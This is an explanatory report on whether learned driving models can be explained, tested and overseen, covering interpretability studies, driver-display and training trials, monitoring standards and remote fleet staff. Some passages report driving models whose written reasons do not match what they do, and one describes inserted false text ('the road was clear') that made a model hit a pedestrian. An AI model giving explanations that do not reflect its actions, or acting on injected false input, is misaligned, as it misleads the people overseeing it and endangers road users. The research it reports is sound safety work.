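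Researchers can also alter the input to test what affects the car's behaviour. When Gagvani and colleagues edited an image to turn a green traffic light red, the planned path changed from driving on to stopping, and some of the model's features changed too. If those features caused the stop, turning them up by hand should make the model brake. Across edits that added red lights, stop signs and pedestrians, the effect went in the expected direction 61% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. The correlation between how strongly a feature responded to an edit and how much it affected braking was only 0.17. Few of the features that accompany a red light seem to make the car stop.

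Song and colleagues mirrored the car's recent sideways movement in its recorded motion, so that a drift to the left appeared as a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre then switched sides, but in every sample they inspected, the written reasoning still correctly justified the original direction.

Even when these methods only partly explain a model, they can help engineers improve it. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) identifies the concepts that most influence the score of each possible path and uses them to correct the model without retraining it.

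### An obstacle the model detects and still hits

*Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) combined several of these methods to find out why Alpamayo-1.5, a model built by NVIDIA, drives into stationary obstacles. The team, which included an NVIDIA researcher, created pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had an obstacle in the car's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. When there was an obstacle, 58.1% of the model's planned paths ran into it.

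Three explanations were possible: the model did not detect the obstacle, it could not plan a stop, or it detected the obstacle but did not respond strongly enough.

The researchers ruled out the first possibility with a simple decoder that used the model's internal numbers to estimate whether an obstacle was present. Given one scene with an obstacle and one without, the decoder would score the scene with the obstacle higher 99.8% of the time.

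To test the second possibility, the researchers used the obstacle's exact position to steer the model's path generator towards stopping short of it. The share of paths that hit the obstacle fell to 14.5%. All of those were in scenes where the obstacle was eight metres away, which left too little room to stop. The model could therefore plan a stop when steered to do so.

That left the third explanation, and further tests supported it. On 120 real recordings, removing the car's recent motion from the input changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. Swapping the written reason for another changed it even less. The model had learned to plan speed mainly by maintaining the car's current speed.

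In another test, a vehicle was stopped eight metres ahead, and the researchers turned it sideways across the lane. The share of written reasons that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned path became 0.41 metres longer. An engineer who read only the reasons would have thought the car was about to stop.

Alpamayo-1.5 also did not correct the error as it got closer. In 24 simulated replays, a car ahead stopped and only braking could prevent a collision. The model slowed down but still hit the car in 13 of them. When the researchers supplied the exact position and steered the model towards stopping, there were no collisions.

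Cercola and colleagues explained a failure by identifying its cause, ruling out two alternatives and finding a possible repair. But they needed full access to the model and many specially built scenes to explain this one kind of failure. The repair is not ready for use in a car, because it relied on the simulator for the obstacle's position. The researchers also tried estimating the position from the model's internal numbers. Even with these estimates, the repair cut the share of paths that hit obstacles at new sites from 65.0% to 11.7%. But the estimates stopped working in a second simulator with different graphics, and after adjustment they still did not reliably distinguish a stopped car from a moving one.

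Nobody at NVIDIA chose to make Alpamayo-1.5 give more weight to its current speed than to an obstacle. Ford's adaptive cruise control also ignored some stationary vehicles, but Ford's engineers had chosen that behaviour and could state the speed at which it began.

### Taking the pedestrian away

Suppose a model outputs "slowing for a pedestrian" and the car slows. An engineer can test whether this explanation is faithful by erasing only the pedestrian from the camera images and running the model again.

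| | The car still slows | The car no longer slows |
|---|---|---|
| **The reason still mentions the pedestrian** | The pedestrian in the images affected neither the words nor the slowing | The pedestrian caused the slowing, but the new reason is false |
| **The reason no longer mentions the pedestrian** | The pedestrian affected the words but did not cause the slowing | The pedestrian caused the slowing, but the words may have played no part |

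If the car still slows after the engineer removes the pedestrian from the scene, the stated reason was not the cause, provided the scene has no other reason to slow, such as a red light beyond the crossing. If the car no longer slows, the pedestrian affected the braking, but the model's explanation may not have. The model could have produced both the explanation and the braking from the same images, without using one to decide the other. To check this, the engineer has to put the pedestrian back and change the explanation.

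In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) carried out both tests. They erased the object a model had named, along with its shadows and reflections, in 425 cases across three models. None of the new reasons described the missing object as still there, so the reasons did depend on the images. But the path did not always change with the reason. In one case, the reason changed from moving right around a truck to moving left, while the path stayed about the same. The paper gives no count of such cases.

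They then edited the reasons of four models without changing the images. The distances below are the average gap between the original and new paths. For edits to the reasons, the distances exclude the effect of a harmless paraphrase.

| Model | Path change when the reason is deleted | Path change when its decision is rewritten | Path change when the cameras are blanked | Path goes in the stated direction, left or right |
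|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m | 187 of 202 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | None | 2.41 m | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA and ORION needed some text before planning but made little use of its meaning. The meaning had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5, though at most a fifth as much as the camera images did. Yet the model's path went in the stated direction less than half the time.

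The direction test may score the Alpamayo models too low. Their explanations often describe moving slightly to one side to pass something. A car that moves left and then returns to its lane, or moves left on a right-hand bend, could end up further right than it started. AutoVLA's left and right paths typically ended about seven metres apart, so its explanations probably described turns, which are easier to score.

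AutoVLA's words matched its path far better than Alpamayo-1.5's did, although AutoVLA's path depended less on its words. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) found a similar contrast in ORION. Its words about speed agreed with its actions in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation. When the researchers gave it a reason it had once written before braking, its planned path shortened by an average of 0.44 metres. The same words in random order shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. High agreement between words and actions is therefore poor evidence that the words cause the actions.

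Alpamayo-1.5 responded to the meaning of text in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. On an empty simulated road, text about a car ahead made it travel 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds. This responsiveness can be dangerous when the text is false. When the researchers inserted the false statement that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials, although it stopped every time without it. The same statement had no effect when a stopped car filled the lane.

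Nguyen and colleagues called the influence of Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning strong, whereas Cercola and colleagues found it very weak. The difference probably comes from the tests. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator whose images were unlike the real video the model was trained on, which they acknowledge may have made the model rely more on text. Cercola and colleagues used real recordings and compared the text with the car's own motion.

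Alpamayo-1.5 also handled obstacles very differently in the two teams' tests. It stopped every time in Nguyen and colleagues' trials without false text, but hit more than half of the stopped cars in Cercola and colleagues' replays. Speed may be part of the reason, since Nguyen and colleagues' simulated car never went faster than about 31 km/h. An engineer who ran only one of these tests could have badly misjudged how the model would behave in the other.

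### Can testing replace understanding?

Makers could reply that they do not need to explain a model if they can show that it drives safely. Doctors similarly prescribe some drugs because trials show that they work, even though nobody knows how.

For road deaths, such a trial would have to be very long. In 2013, American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If deaths occur independently and at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

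$$P = e^{-rn}$$

To be 95% confident that a car's death rate is no worse than *r*, its makers need so many miles without a death that a car with that rate would have only a 5% chance of achieving it:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05$$

$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{r} = \frac{2.996}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

If one person dies during the test, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. Even then, the makers would have shown only that the car is no worse than an average that includes drunk drivers and old cars.

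A large fleet can cover that distance, but the calculation assumes that the software stays the same. A company with 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need almost four years to reach 275 million miles. If it updates the software every month, each version drives only about six million miles. Driving that far without a death shows, with 95% confidence, only that the death rate is below about 50 per 100 million miles, or 46 times the American average.

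The company could still count the earlier miles if it showed that each version is nearly the same as the last, but to show that, engineers have to know what the update changed. In a staged system, they can replace the planning program and concentrate their tests on planning and its connections to the other stages. If they retrain an end-to-end model, its response to almost anything may change. They can run the new version through thousands of old scenes, but those cover only the situations that somebody recorded or thought to simulate.

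Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner. For an event 100 times as common as a death, the same calculation requires only 2.75 million miles. But fewer minor crashes do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. An update could prevent bumps in car parks but make the car slower to respond to a stopped lorry on a motorway.

Recorded driving may contain very few of the situations that matter most. Cercola and colleagues searched nuScenes, a widely used collection of driving data, for moments when a car was still heading at speed towards a stationary obstacle in its path. They found only a handful of frames, because human drivers usually avoid that position. They also tested Alpamayo-1.5 on 273 similar scenes from another set of real recordings, where most of the obstacles were cars parked at the kerb. Only 2.5% of its planned paths hit an obstacle, compared with 58.1% in the scenes the researchers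 had designed, so testing on the recordings alone would have shown little sign of the fault.

A long road test can also miss rare events. If a situation occurs once in a billion miles on average, a fleet has a 76% chance of driving 275 million miles without meeting it. This hardly affects the average death rate if the situation affects one car at a time. But the calculation assumes that deaths are independent, and every car in the fleet runs the same software. A power cut that turned off a city's traffic lights could expose the same fault in hundreds of cars in one evening.

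### Predicting, explaining and guaranteeing

For an engineer, predicting a car's behaviour means knowing in advance what it will do, explaining it means identifying the cause, and guaranteeing it means showing that the car will never do a particular thing.

The evidence best supports the claim that engineers can predict what the software will do, within limits. An engineer who has the software and a recorded scene can run the model on that scene and see what it plans, even if she doesn't know why. After enough runs, she can predict how often it will fail in similar conditions. She has much less basis for predicting what it will do in a situation unlike any she has tested, which is where a correct explanation would help most.

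Engineers can now explain some failures, but no study has shown that they can explain any given failure on demand. Investigators also need the model's original input so they can rerun the model and test the effect of changes. The Ford in the Philadelphia crash saved too little sensor data for investigators to recreate the car's view for a driving model.

Guarantees about the software's behaviour have the least support. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* lists verification and safety guarantees among the main concerns about end-to-end designs. Cercola and colleagues' repair prevented a collision in all 24 replays, but with so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 12% at 95% confidence. Engineers can guarantee some simpler behaviour by adding ordinary code around the model, such as a limit on the speed it can command. A rule that the car must brake for every pedestrian would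 work only when the car detected the pedestrian, and detection usually depends on a learned model too.

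## Trials of displays, explanations, training and driver monitoring

Level 2 cars still depend on their drivers to catch mistakes, because engineers cannot yet guarantee what a learned driving model will do. Researchers and carmakers have tried to help drivers with displays, training, designs that keep their hands busy, and cameras that check where they are looking.

Trials of these remedies measure whether drivers feel better informed, understand the car correctly, or intervene in time. A remedy can improve one of these without improving the others. A questionnaire can measure how informed drivers feel, but measuring understanding requires a test with right answers, and measuring intervention requires an event in which the driver has to act.

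### Displays of what the car detects and plans

A good display could warn the driver of a silent failure. If the windscreen showed a box around every object the car had detected, the driver in the earlier lorry example could see, before the car was due to brake, that the lorry had no box.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this idea on 48 drivers in a simulator, in four groups of 12. One group saw coloured boxes and labels on the objects the car had detected. Another saw a green line marking the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds. A third group saw both, and the fourth saw neither. Each driver took a city route on which the car failed six times without sounding an alarm, for example when a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked car. During these failures, the box was missing or the line ran straight through the hazard.

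| Display | Self-rated awareness, compared with no display | Trust in the car, compared with no display |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.6 points higher | No clear difference |
| Planned path | No clear difference | 15.5 points higher |
| Both | No clear difference | 20.8 points higher |

The awareness scale ran up to 7, and the average trust score was about 46. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the choice of display made no statistically significant difference. Lighting and visibility mattered far more. When drivers took over, they had 0.6 seconds less to spare at night and 1.1 seconds less if the hazard had started out hidden.

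Wang, He and colleagues still concluded that the displays helped indirectly. In a second analysis, all three displays raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness, and drivers with higher ratings took over successfully more often. But drivers gave these ratings after each event, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence them. A driver who had just braked for a pedestrian, for example, might rate her awareness higher because she had braked. The same analysis also estimated that showing the planned path had a direct negative effect on takeovers, about as large as its indirect benefit, but this estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

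The trial may have missed a real benefit of the display, because with so few drivers it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The simulator also paused as soon as a driver braked or turned the wheel far enough, so the trial did not test whether the driver would have avoided the hazard.

Drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted it more, even though they gave their ratings just after the car had failed. They were not clearly better at taking over. In another simulator study, *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), drivers who trusted the automation more monitored it less attentively. If the same happens over months of ownership, a display that makes the car seem easier to understand could leave its driver less prepared to take over.

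Drivers in the silent-failure trial had practised on one failure beforehand, so they knew what a missing box meant. An owner whose car has boxed every vehicle for a year may not notice a missing box. Boxes also can't reveal every fault. Alpamayo-1.5, the NVIDIA model that detected obstacles and still planned to drive into them, could have boxed a stopped car correctly. The line showing the planned path would have revealed the problem, but drivers who saw both the boxes and the line felt less aware than those who saw only boxes, perhaps because the view was too cluttered.

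### Confidence displays and spoken reasons

In a 2013 Swedish simulator study, Helldin and colleagues had 59 drivers travel through snow and showed some of them a continuous display of the uncertainty in the car's ability to drive itself. Those drivers took over faster when they needed to, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the car less. The planned-path display had raised trust without clearly improving takeovers, so higher trust is poor evidence that a display works.

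More recently, Lee and Pitts found that showing the car's confidence in detecting obstacles can make handovers safer, according to *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). But a confidence display helps only if the car's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If the car classified the lorry as open road with high confidence, the display would show high confidence as the car drove into it. In San Antonio, Ford's monitoring system similarly had high confidence in a wrong assessment of the driver's attention.

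Spoken messages can also explain a car's actions. In 2015, Koo and colleagues tested a simulated car that braked by itself and announced what it was doing, why, both, or neither. People drove worst when they heard only what the car was doing. They preferred to hear only the reason, but they drove most safely when they heard both, even though they found that more unpleasant.

The reasons in that experiment were true because the researchers had written them. A learned model may produce a reason that has little to do with what the car will do next. If a driver hears that her car is stopping for a vehicle ahead when it isn't, she may relax just when she needs to brake.

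### What training should teach

In *Mental models and driver takeover in automated vehicles*, Nasser, Morrison and Wiggins (2025) of Macquarie University reviewed 38 studies of how drivers' mental models relate to their takeovers. They concluded that training and better design both appear to improve drivers' understanding and performance. They thought continuous feedback about the state of the automation was especially promising, and suggested that combining it with training might work best.

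Nasser favours design over training. He told Downes that it was unrealistic to expect people to take a course whenever they bought a car with new features. China's Ministry of Public Security, by contrast, issued guidelines in 2025 that require carmakers to train users of Level 2 and Level 3 systems, according to Wang, Wang and colleagues.

*Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (DeGuzman and Donmez, 2024) compared training about where the automation fails with training about the driver's responsibilities and with no training. Participants drove a simulated car with automation and a system that monitored their attention.

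In DeGuzman and Donmez's study, drivers taught about the system's limitations took over more slowly than untrained drivers. Drivers taught about their responsibilities took over about as quickly as untrained drivers, and made fewer long glances (at least three seconds) at a distracting task when there were no signs of trouble on the road.

Knowing the car's limitations may still be useful. The responsibility training had extra benefits in events it had specifically covered, where drivers looked more at the early signs of trouble. But a list of limitations may lead drivers to assume that the car can handle anything not on the list, or to spend time working out whether an event matches it. Either could explain the slower takeovers, but the experiment tested neither. A written exam on the limitations would not have revealed the problem, because it measures what drivers understand and not how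 they intervene.

### Instruction and practice

A 15-minute lesson can change what drivers do during a planned Level 3 handover. The University of Nottingham's *Driver training essential to meet demands of automated vehicles of the future* (2020) describes a simulator study of two groups of experienced drivers. One group read a document based on a car manual, and the other watched a narrated presentation that taught a routine called CHAT ("check, assess and takeover").

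| After the car asked the driver to take over | CHAT lesson | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until first glance at the road | 7.3 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Average time spent still glancing at the other task | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Drivers who noticed a car following too closely | 90% | 24% |

These differences are large, but the comparison favoured the lesson. The manual was for a car with Level 2 features, while the simulated car had Level 3, so its readers had learned about the wrong kind of system. The lesson also told drivers to check around them, which the researchers then measured, and they acknowledge that the training probably motivated drivers to behave in a particular way. Even after the lesson, drivers took 7.3 seconds on average to look at the road, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 219 metres. That may be fine when the car warns drivers well before its motorway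 stretch ends, but not when it meets an unexpected obstacle.

Wang, Wang and colleagues compared instruction with and without practice in 48 people who had held a licence for less than a year and had never used driver-assistance features. A third learned only how to operate the Level 3 system. Another third also discussed crashes and learned about the system's limits, distraction and their legal responsibilities. The rest had the same instruction as the second group and then practised four takeovers, with feedback after each one.

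All the drivers then drove in a simulator while doing mental tasks on a screen. Four times, the car signalled them to take over, six or ten seconds before they reached roadworks or thick fog. Drivers who had received instruction alone resumed control 0.85 seconds sooner than those who had learned only the basics, and those who had also practised did so 0.82 seconds sooner. A car at 108 km/h travels about 25 metres in either time.

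Practice therefore did not make takeovers faster, perhaps because every driver, including those in the basic group, had already handled one takeover in a warm-up drive. People tend to be faster on their second takeover than on their first, so the warm-up may have provided most of the available gain. Practice did help in other ways. Compared with the basic group, drivers who had practised looked around more widely during the self-paced task and kept closer to the middle of the lane after taking over.

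The trained drivers also looked at the task screen less before the car asked them to take over. Those with instruction alone spent about 15 percentage points less of their time looking at it than the basic group, and those who had practised spent about 23 points less. They may have taken over sooner partly because they were already watching the road. That makes them safer, but Level 3 is supposed to free drivers from watching, and the group that had practised completed fewer of the tasks than either of the others. The trained drivers trusted the car no more or less than the basic group, so trust does not explain the difference in their behaviour.

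Neither simulator study shows how long the benefits last, which matters because a Level 3 owner may go months without an urgent takeover. Owners also have to be willing to train. *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (Greatbatch, Young and colleagues, 2025) studied whether drivers engaged with training but did not test whether the training worked.

### Sharing the steering

Carmakers can also keep drivers involved by letting them steer while the car is steering. When a driver moves to one side of her lane to leave room for a lorry, some cars keep lane centring on, so that she feels it working through the wheel, while others switch it off as soon as she steers.

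Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners of Ford, Nissan, Tesla and General Motors cars for IIHS. The Ford and Nissan systems stayed on when the driver steered, while Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise switched off. Owners watched videos of a car like their own overtaking a pickup truck with a trailer, then said what they would do. In one video the truck drove close to the lane line, and in another it first swerved in and out of its lane.

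Ford and Nissan owners were 40% less likely than Tesla and General Motors owners to say they would keep both hands off the wheel beside the truck that drove close to the line, and 48% less likely beside the one that swerved. The absolute differences were small because few owners in either group said they would keep their hands off. For the swerving truck, about 5% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would, compared with about 10% of Tesla and General Motors owners. On an empty stretch of road, the two groups hardly differed.

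The word "may" is warranted in the title of IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. Survey participants watched a video and said what they would do, and earlier studies found that drivers misjudge their own attention. Owners also chose their cars, so people who like to keep their hands on the wheel may have been more likely to buy a Nissan.

The survey gives stronger evidence about understanding. Most owners of each of the four makes believed that their lane centring stayed on when they steered. In Teslas and General Motors cars it switches off, so most of those owners were wrong. An owner with this mistaken belief could move over for a lorry and then relax her grip, expecting the car to keep steering after it has stopped. This weakens the argument that switching lane centring off prevents mode confusion, which assumes the driver will know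 that she alone is steering.

Most drivers also do not want to share the steering. In each group, 13% to 18% of owners preferred to be involved in the steering, while 66% to 76% preferred to let the system handle it. There is also little steering to share on a straight motorway. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, IIHS goes further and argues that Level 2 systems should not change lanes or overtake without the driver's input, which would give drivers decisions to make as well as a wheel to hold.

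Push notifications could give drivers something to respond to when they have no steering to do. *Examining Driver Vigilance in Partially Automated Vehicles* (2025) studied how these notifications affect vigilance. If the vigilance decrement comes from boredom, an occasional notification might make drivers more alert, but if it comes from monitoring exhausting their attention, a notification would use up more of it. A driver may answer every notification promptly and still miss a stopped lorry, so a useful trial has to count the hazards drivers detect as well as the notifications they answer.

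### How driver monitoring works

Most Level 2 cars monitor the driver with steering-wheel sensors or a driver-facing camera, according to IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation*. Many wheel sensors measure the turning force on the wheel, so they may miss a hand that rests on it without moving, and some can register a weight attached to the rim as a hand. A camera system tracks the direction of the driver's head and eyes, assigns each glance to a zone, such as the windscreen or the central screen, and times how long the driver looks away.

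The alerts usually escalate. In the Ford cars from San Antonio and Philadelphia, the first alert came after the driver had looked away for five seconds. If that alert was only a message on the instrument panel and the driver still did not look up, the car added a chime three seconds later.

At 108 km/h a car covers 150 metres in five seconds. If the first alert came after five seconds, a driver who looked away when the stopped lorry was 150 metres ahead would get it as she hit the lorry. If it came after three seconds, she would have 60 metres left, and even if she reacted within a second and braked hard, she would still hit the lorry at about 79 km/h. Alerts on this timescale cannot reliably save a driver who looks away at the wrong moment, so they have to work mainly by conditioning drivers to look away less often.

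Drivers learn from alerts, but they may learn to satisfy the system without paying attention. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* reports that in the month-long trials of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which required hands on the wheel, some drivers did things such as eat or check their phones while obeying the system's rules. IIHS president David Harkey said that people who learn that paying attention "means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds" will do that.

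A camera-based monitor is harder to satisfy without looking up, but with Ford's system a driver could learn to flick her eyes to the road and back. Cameras also can't detect whether a driver has understood what she saw. The Boeing 747 pilots who looked at a mode label without working out what it meant would have passed any gaze test.

### What the standards require

Euro NCAP, a European organisation that rates the safety of new cars, sets the strictest detailed limits. Carmakers can sell a car that fails its tests, but the car must pass them to get a top rating. The NTSB compared Euro NCAP's criteria with the system in the two Fords.

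| | Ford's 2022 system | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that restarts the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held near the top of the wheel | Counted as looking at the road | Must detect it in specified positions |

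Euro NCAP's limits would prevent the most extreme inattention that Ford's system allowed. A driver could satisfy them by repeatedly looking away for just under three seconds and then watching the road for two, but she would be watching the road about 41% of the time, compared with as little as 4% under Ford's system.

Even these limits might not have prevented the San Antonio crash. The driver's last alert would have come at least two seconds sooner, with the Honda still more than 330 metres away. But if he had then watched the road for two seconds, the count would have restarted. His three glances at the screen just before the crash, totalling four seconds, would have broken neither limit.

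IIHS has had its own test since March 2024. Its testers check how well a system tracks the driver's head and eyes, whether it detects an object the size and shape of a phone in the driver's hand, and whether they can fool it by attaching a weight to the steering wheel. As with Euro NCAP, a car with a poor result can still be sold.

The European Union has required new models since 2024, and all new vehicles since July 2026, to have a system that tracks the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The system must work both in manual driving and with automation on. A separate United Nations rule, Regulation No. 171, came into force in September 2024 and covers Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it. It requires the car to monitor whether the driver is engaged, escalate its warnings if she is not, and stop if she remains unresponsive.

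The United States had no equivalent standard when the NTSB reported in March 2026. In 2020 the board had asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. SAE never replied, and NHTSA said SAE had shown little interest. NHTSA continued its own research and presented early results in November 2025, but had not turned them into a rule.

In letters dated April 2026, the NTSB (2026) recommended that NHTSA act alone to require driver monitoring in all new cars capable of Level 2. The systems would have to warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up over time, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. The phone requirement may be stricter than Euro NCAP's test, because the phone positions in that test are below the driver's view through the windscreen. The board also wants alerts that use more than one sense, such as sight and sound,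 and are timed to keep the driver's eyes off the road as briefly as possible, but it did not set a limit in seconds. It asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

The NTSB also asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would limit how fast each system may drive, based on what it can handle. A lower limit would help even when monitoring fails. If the car in the lorry example were travelling at 72 km/h and its driver looked away for three seconds, starting 150 metres from the lorry, the driver could then brake hard and stop with about 40 metres to spare.

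## Driverless fleets: the work of remote staff

The remote staff who support driverless vehicles may watch them for signs of trouble, advise a vehicle that has requested help, or steer one from a distance.

In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies which of these jobs their remote staff did. All seven described a service that mainly gives advice. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless lorries, replied that its staff can only offer information, and that a lorry acts on a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so. Waymo stated more explicitly that its agents do not watch vehicles to see whether one needs help, because the software determines when to send a request.

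Removing the driver also removes the monitor. A remote agent who answers a specific question within seconds has little trouble staying alert, but she sees only the situations that the software flags as doubtful, so she can't protect against failures it doesn't detect.

As a last resort, Tesla also lets its remote staff take control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that lets specially trained staff move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

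### One request and a wrong answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so traffic had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the Waymo stopped before any other vehicle did and sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

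Companies differ in what they show the staff who answer a car's requests. Zoox, another robotaxi company, shows its staff what the car detects and what it plans to do. Motional's agents can see through the exterior cameras and sensors but not into the cabin. Waymo's agents handle requests ranging from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and they need a certificate for each type. The car's software can reject a suggested path. In one example Waymo gave Markey, a car delayed following a path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

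Waymo's software remained in control throughout the Austin incident in the sense that only it could steer and brake, but the remote agent's answer determined what the car did. The software sends a question when its own assessment is uncertain, so it has much less basis for rejecting the answer than for rejecting a path when its sensors detect an obstacle.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the report by Markey's office, reasonably cites the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The report also raises the possibility that a slow connection gave the agent an outdated picture, which seems unlikely, since the car was standing still and the stop arms stayed out. The NTSB had not determined the cause when it described the incident in March. Waymo judges its agents on handling time as well as correctness, so haste is one possibility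 to investigate.

Remote staff also respond to crashes. NTSB investigators reported that a Waymo car braked from 17 mph but still hit a child in Santa Monica, California, and that an agent called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries. No remote adviser could have helped in the moments before impact.

### Staff, delays and the missing figure

Waymo (2026) reported that in February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per agent. Half the agents worked in the United States and half in the Philippines.

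| Company | Where remote staff work | One-way signal delay, in milliseconds | Training or working hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Retraining every six months |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140, at worst 500 | Ten-minute break per 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 to staff, 80 back to the car | About 60 days of training |
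| Nuro | United States | 200 | Fatigue-management programme |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 | Extra training when tools or service areas change |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | 7.5 hours of active work per shift |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | 12-hour shifts |

Markey's office criticised Waymo for using agents abroad who have no American driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them in local road rules and keeps the most complex tasks for a team in the United States. The agent in the Austin case was in Michigan, but no company has published error rates by location, so nobody outside Waymo can tell whether the agents abroad make more mistakes.

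The signal delays matter for steering, since a car at 10 mph covers 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. They matter much less for a stopped car waiting for advice. The total time from request to answer is more important there, and Waymo put it at "a matter of seconds" on average but gave no worst case.

All seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars request help. Waymo's staffing puts a rough limit on how often its agents could answer requests. Its cars drove about 4 million miles a week, and 70 agents on duty at all times work 11,760 hours a week, so each agent-hour covered about 340 miles. If every request took one minute, agents working without pause could have answered at most one request per 5.7 miles. The true rate must be lower, because agents take breaks and wait for work. Waymo added that its software resolves most requests before an agent answers, which this limit doesn't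 count.

Motional reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The mix of problems changed, but the total number of interactions could have risen or fallen.

### Why averages mislead

Suppose a company runs 1,000 cars, each of which requests help once in ten hours, and each request takes one minute to answer. The average number of staff it keeps busy is

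$$1{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.67$$

Two people may not be enough, because requests bunch up by chance even when they are unrelated. The first two rows below use a standard formula from telephone engineering, which assumes that requests arrive independently and vary in length around the one-minute average.

| Invented situation | Staff | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Independent requests | 2 | 76% of cars have to wait, and the average wait is 2.3 minutes |
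| Independent requests | 5 | 3% of cars have to wait, and the average wait is under a second |
| All 1,000 cars request help at once | 20 | The last answer comes after 50 minutes |
| The same, and each car has another request five minutes after every answer | 20 | The queue never clears, and each car waits about 44 minutes every time |

Twenty people, who look like far too many on an ordinary day, are far too few when one event affects the whole fleet. In the last row, the staff answer 20 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer every 50 minutes. In that time, a car drives for five minutes, waits for 44, and spends one receiving the answer.

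A yearly average would hide the bad evening almost completely. If the cars run around the clock, they make 876,000 requests in an ordinary year. Suppose staff answer all of these immediately, but one evening every car makes an extra request at the same moment. With 20 staff, the cars wait 24.5 minutes on average that evening and 49 at most, but the average wait for the whole year is only 1.7 seconds.

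### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco one Saturday, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation before they cross. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo confirmed that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays this caused added to congestion.

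The times below come from Waymo's January 2026 filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | Waymo cars begin to meet dark signals, without notable trouble |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
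| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume |
| 5:28 p.m. | Ambulance staff call Waymo's hotline about a car in their way; the ambulance arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call about a car blocking a fire crew, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

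Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo at first declined to give the regulator stoppage figures. Three weeks later, Waymo disclosed that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, an average of just under two per car. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, mistaking the number of stops for the number of cars. Waymo's count includes some stops in ordinary traffic jams. More than 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases.

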